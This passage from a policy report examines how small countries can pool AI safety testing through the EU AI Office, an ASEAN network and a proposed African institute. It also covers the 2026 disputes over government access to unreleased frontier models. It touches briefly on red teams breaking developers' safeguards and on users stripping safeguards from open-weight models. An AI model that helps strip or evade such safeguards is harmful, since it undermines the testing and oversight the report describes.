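The European Union goes further than the network because its members jointly pay for the AI Office, although each still staffs its own authorities for most AI systems other than general-purpose models. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, making the office larger than most national institutes. But the staff includes lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, and only one unit specialises in AI safety, so the office probably has fewer people who test models than the British institute.

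This costs a small member state little. Estonia produces about 0.2% of the Union's national income. If it paid that share of the AI Office's €46.5 million in set-up funding, it contributed roughly €100,000, or 7 cents per Estonian. The hypothetical national institute would cost each Estonian $6.60 a year. Sharing costs by income also avoids the problem Iceland, Estonia and New Zealand had in the earlier example, because the members have already agreed how to fund the common budget and do not have to bargain over each new office.

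Estonia gives up some control in return. The AI Office works for the Commission, and Estonia can't order it to test a model in Estonian or to study an attack on Estonian public services. Each member state has one seat on the AI Board, which advises the Commission, so Malta has the same formal say there as Germany. A government that wanted quick answers to its own questions would still need its own experts.

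The AI Act lets member states draw on a shared scientific panel. Under Article 68, the Commission appoints up to 60 experts who are independent of AI developers. They also help the AI Office evaluate models and warn it of serious risks. Under Article 69, member states may have to pay for this help, but the fees must leave all of them with effective access to the experts. This comes close to solving the problem of a small institute without enough work for a biologist, since a country pays only for the days it needs and the expert keeps another job.

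But the panel could not replace a national team. If each of the 60 experts had 20 days a year to spare and the AI Office used half of that time, the 27 member states would get about 22 days of expert time each per year. That is enough to answer a few hard questions, provided the national authority's staff can identify them.

The Act also provides for shared laboratories. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure", which tests products for national authorities, gives them technical advice and develops new methods. For products in general, EU law lets the Commission choose a member state's public laboratory for this role. A small country with one strong research centre could therefore specialise in one kind of test and carry it out for other member states, much as Sweden and the Netherlands do with medicines.

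The 2026 amendments to the Act began with a Commission proposal in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems and to give the AI Office supervision of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. Moving that supervision to Brussels would spare small authorities some of their most difficult cases. A delay would give them longer to recruit, but it would also let finance ministries put off funding the posts. The slow start on naming national contact points suggests that some ministries would do so.

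Countries outside the EU can take part in this arrangement only if they accept EU law. Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein usually adopt EU product rules through the European Economic Area, so the AI Act may come to apply to them too, but New Zealand has no such route.

### The ASEAN network

Pooling an institute is harder in South-East Asia. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven members, from Brunei, with fewer than half a million people, to Indonesia, with more than 280 million. ASEAN has no common court or parliament and makes decisions by consensus.

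ASEAN adopted a declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) at its Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia had proposed the network and led a feasibility study after the region's digital ministers endorsed the idea in January 2025. In MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), the Malaysian government describes a network that would support two existing committees of officials, promote research and help members at different stages of development. The government expected the network to have a permanent secretariat in Malaysia.

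The network will be voluntary and non-binding. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, its tasks include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national safeguards. The leaders' declaration was mostly a request for a more detailed plan, though CADE's title describes it as a launch. Ministers still had to work out how the network would operate and how to fund it.

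That plan was due in January 2026. The US-ASEAN Business Council expected the headquarters to open early in the year, with its own secretariat and a governing council of senior officials (*ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025). Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reports that the digital ministers endorsed the declaration at their January meeting and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, spoke of training, safeguards and preparing regulators, but Bernama's report of his statement mentions no budget or staff.

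By July, nine months after the declaration, the network still did not formally exist. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, promised in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) that it "will be formally established within this year". Neither ASEAN nor Malaysia appears to have announced funding, named staff or published a test result for it.

Slow progress is normal for a new regional body and doesn't mean the safety network will fail. In its May 2026 summit statement, ASEAN (2026) was still welcoming progress in making its joint cyber emergency team operational, more than a year and a half after the team's launch. The statement's long chapter on the economy, which covers digital policy, has several paragraphs on AI for small businesses and none on the safety network. Governments may have seen no news to report, but the network was evidently not their main AI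 project that spring.

ASEAN has made more progress with shared equipment. In the same statement, it welcomed its first joint supercomputing facility, which is open to every member and offers 4.2 petaflops of computing power. ASEAN did not specify how it measured this, so the facility could match between four and 60 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, depending on the type of calculation. Researchers in Laos or Cambodia could test a large public model in their own languages if the true figure is close to 60, but would need smaller models if it is close to four. In either case, they would have to share the machine with scientists from every other field.

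Funding the safety network will be awkward because its members differ so much in size and wealth. ASEAN funds its general secretariat with equal contributions. If it split the $6 million of shared costs in the earlier example the same way, each of the eleven members would pay about $545,000, which is about $1.20 per person in Brunei and a fifth of a cent per person in Indonesia. Equal shares also tend to limit a budget to what the poorest member will accept. Malaysia could pay more as host, but the network would then depend heavily on one government's interest in it.

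Singapore is the obvious source of technical help, since it already has an institute, maintains Moonshot and led much of the joint testing. It takes over the ASEAN chair after the Philippines, but so far its plans for that year lean towards the use of AI. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports that they include shared AI tools for the region's companies and easier movement of data across borders. Even a small joint test in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese would give the safety network's members something they could not get from the British.

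### The proposal for an African institute

Africa has even more to gain from sharing, because many of its countries have small public budgets. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposed an African AI Safety Institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly forum at the African Union. It noted that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya had joined the international network in 2024. The risks it emphasised include election interference with fake videos, job losses and dependence on foreign companies for data and computing.

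Sharing an institute would greatly reduce the cost to each country. If the African Union's 55 members split the $9 million institute equally, each would pay about $164,000 a year. A country with a total public budget of $500 million would spend 0.03% of it, compared with 1.8% if it funded the institute alone.

Shared languages strengthen the case for a joint institute. Icelandic tests are useful almost only to Iceland, but people speak Swahili in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and eastern Congo, and Hausa in Nigeria and Niger. One good set of tests in either language can therefore serve more than one government, and a joint institute's work fits its members better than it would if each had a separate language. If translating and marking one set of prompts cost $20,000 per language (an invented figure), covering 25 languages would cost $500,000.

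The institute would still need governments willing to pay for it every year. The African Union depends on foreign donors for much of its programme spending, and donors would probably be the first to fund an AI institute. The Caribbean medicines unit and PASO both started with donor money, and years later neither had secure funding.

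## Access to unreleased models

An African institute with secure funding would still have no right to American companies' newest models and would have to ask for them. In September 2026, even Britain's institute, the best funded in the world, did not get access to one of these models.

### What early access is worth

A tester with pre-deployment access can report a flaw while the developer still has time to fix it. The tester's government can also prepare before criminals get hold of the model.

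Mythos Preview illustrates the second benefit. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. According to the New York Times article in The Indian Express, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement. The UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), dated 15 April, cited those tests when it warned companies that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

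Estonian companies could read the same letter, so on that occasion Estonia lost little by not having access. But it could not check the findings or put its own questions to the model.

Waiting for public release is also becoming a poorer substitute for early access, because developers now hold back some of their strongest models. In September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to the US government and a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* reports Google's claim that Argon had found a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, which other advanced models had missed. A country without access to such a model can't test it or use it to look for flaws in its own hospitals' software.

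The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, criticised Britain's reliance on voluntary agreements for access in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. A year later, a member of parliament asked whether the British institute would get statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the exchange.

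### The British dispute of 2026

On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, explains that Anthropic suspended the models for all customers because blocking only foreign nationals would have been difficult. The restrictions were temporary. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that, four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain's AI safety institute had received both models before their release.

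The order still showed how quickly the US government could act. It also weakens the case for placing a small country's testers in San Francisco, since an Icelander working there would have lost access along with everyone in Reykjavik.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received it before launch, although comparable American organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute.

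The institute confirmed the main point in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the institute as saying that, at the time of the release, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, also wrote that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The letter therefore establishes only that the institute lost access to one important model.

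On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request is therefore fairly well supported, although all of these sources were anonymous. OpenAI declined to comment.

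It is less certain that the request explains the loss of Mythos 5.1. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that when Anthropic announced the model, it said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The American official described the review as "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, American reviewers had presumably finished with Astra before the British tested it.

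On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as an American reversal, as does a Telegraph report that Butcher (2026) summarises in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. But Narayan spoke of work to "retain" access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

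The tests of Argon, the only model Narayan named, are on the record. But Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the tests don't show that those two companies are free to share again. Narayan predicted that the institute would be able to test the latest models, saying he was "very confident".

Outsiders will struggle to find out more. In January 2026, Narayan told parliament that the government gives no running commentary on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Trump administration also declined to publish its AI security framework, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports. A small country that built an institute to test unreleased models would spend money without knowing the rules for getting access to them.

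### Whether spending buys access

The dispute could discourage small countries from seeking access to unreleased models. Britain's institute has a much larger budget than the American centre, but the money did not secure access to Mythos 5.1. The American government was first in line because the developers are American. Britain then relied on diplomacy to keep its place. Narayan credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Iceland has fewer such opportunities and less to offer in return.

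Spending also appears to help an institute gain access. Developers benefit from a good tester. The British red team tells them how it broke their safeguards, and they try to fix the problem and report back. A state institute can also offer tests that draw on government secrets. The British institute has evaluated more than 30 advanced models, according to CEPA, an American policy institute, and de Zoete attributed its access to "trusted relationships" with developers. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Britain but not to Canada or Australia, which spend less than a tenth as much on their institutes. Canada and Australia belong to the same intelligence alliance as Britain and the United States, so friendship with Washington does not explain the difference.

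But Britain also started first. Its prime minister met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023, before any other country had an institute. A newcomer with the same budget might not get the same access.

The two conclusions are compatible, because access requires both a willing developer and a US government that does not object. Spending can persuade the developer but has much less influence on the US government.

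Even a developer willing to share unreleased models has reasons to limit the number of testers. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 flaws and each tester independently finds 60% of them. The first finds 60, the second adds 24, the third about 10 and the fourth fewer than four. If each tester has a 1% chance of leaking something valuable, the fourth adds almost as much risk as the first. Real leak risks are hard to estimate. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, a 2026 report by Louise Marie Hurel and two co-authors found that the security risks of giving outside evaluators access, including theft by state-backed hackers, remain poorly mapped. A developer that cannot judge how secure a new institute is will probably stay with the ones it knows.

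A small institute has a better chance of getting access to unreleased models if it finds flaws that others miss. Estonia, for example, could specialise in attacks on digital identity systems, which nearly all its residents use. A developer would have little reason to risk sharing an unreleased model for a second-rate copy of the British network attack test.

Preparing to test unreleased models costs money whether or not a developer provides one. If secure premises, vetting and ready-made tests added $2 million a year to an institute's budget, and it had a one-in-five chance of receiving an important model in any year, it would spend an average of $10 million on preparation for each year in which it received one. That is more than the annual budget of the hypothetical 25-person institute. A small country could sensibly postpone this spending until a developer had agreed to provide a model.

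### Which results can travel

A country without access might still learn from those that have it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes should pass on to the international network. She asks whether the information includes a company's secrets, and whether a leak would help someone misuse a model or build a more powerful one. Her answers put it into three groups:

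| Proposed treatment | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts, test results after a model's release |
| Hold back by default | Test results before release, access to the model, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reports of cyberattacks on developers |

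A small country can therefore expect to get the tools but not the early warning. Pre-release test results become easier to share once the model is out, but by then attackers may have it too. Results don't always have to wait for a public release, though. Britain published its findings on Mythos Preview while access was still limited to a few partners.

Detailed methods are awkward to share because instructions for drawing out a dangerous ability also help people who want to use it. But without those methods, an Estonian tester cannot repeat the British work. Thurnherr notes that the level of detail matters, so an institute could tell its partners what a model could do and which systems to protect without sharing the method.

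She gives the large institutes selfish reasons to share. If governments agree on tests, developers do not face conflicting demands, and foreign researchers can contribute their own work. But she warns against a "monoculture" in which everyone depends on the same research. Singapore found a scoring error by comparing its results with those of two partners, which supports her warning.

Thurnherr's framework is based on argument, and she admits that its categories are broad. She also foresaw that the British and American institutes might lose their information advantage. If the US government reviews models before Britain gets them, it could also set conditions on what Britain tells others.

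Thurnherr suggests sharing the most sensitive material with individual trusted allies instead of the whole network. Norway, with fewer than six million people, took a step in that direction in November 2026, when it agreed with Britain to explore closer cooperation between the AI Security Institute and AI Norway, a government body. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* mentions sharing good testing practice and exchanging knowledge of what advanced systems can do, but it does not commit either country to sharing unreleased models or the results of testing them.

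### Work that needs no early access

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the most dependable models for a small institute to study. Its staff can run them on their own computers, and no developer or foreign government can take back a copy. These models also pose real dangers, because users can remove their safeguards. But the strongest models are usually not open-weight, so results may understate what an attacker with a better model could do.

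An institute can start testing a model sold as a service on the day it is released. It may be too late to change the model by then, but a ministry can still decide whether to buy it, which records to connect it to and what an agent may do without human approval. The local-language tests described earlier can also be run at this stage.

Testing the country's own systems may be more useful than another general evaluation. Narayan said two British government pilots had used advanced AI to help find and deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities. He also said the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These are a minister's figures, and they don't show how serious the weaknesses were. But a small state could run similar pilots with models already on sale, and it has fewer systems to check.

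Someone also has to turn foreign findings into advice. After Britain published its Mythos results, an Estonian expert could have worked out within days which public networks resembled the weakly defended one in the test. That work requires a cyber specialist who knows those networks, but it doesn't require Anthropic's permission.

### Legal power to demand a model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to give it access to a general-purpose model on the EU market, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can use this power when the company's documents do not settle whether the model complies with the Act, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these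 rules since August 2026.

This power is weaker for unreleased models, because the Act applies mainly to models that a company has put on the EU market. Offering a model only to American organisations does not count. If the US government prohibited a company from sharing a model that the EU demanded, the company could avoid the conflict by keeping the model off the EU market. In September Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5, while Mythos 5.1 stayed in the United States. Despite its legal power, the EU had no better access than Britain.

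Small member states benefit indirectly. Under Article 75, a national authority that is investigating a high-risk product but cannot get information about the model inside it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Estonia could use this to settle a case about a medical product, but it would not get the model to run its own tests.

A small country outside the EU could pass its own law requiring access, but a developer would lose almost nothing by leaving a market like Iceland, which has less than a thousandth of the EU's population. Australia's planned regulator will show whether a market of 28 million people is large enough to make developers comply.

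### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Small countries might have more influence if they act together. The appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 had 22 signatories at first, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and Singapore.

The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "trusted evaluation". It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

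The call does not provide for shared testing. Its reference to "trusted evaluation" comes closest, but the text names no laboratory, budget or deadline, and does not specify who would do the evaluating or see the results. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* adds that the call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of signatories. The United States and China have the most leading developers, and Britain's government has the most experienced testers.

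Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* reports that Norway's prime minister compared the proposed body to the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors work under agreements with the states they inspect, so an AI equivalent would need American consent to examine American models. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

A regional arrangement needs fewer countries to agree. Norway will make the safety of advanced AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, as Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports. The eight Nordic and Baltic countries together have about 34 million people, more than Australia. They could begin by testing public models together and jointly asking developers for early access to unreleased ones, building on Norway's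 new link to the British institute.
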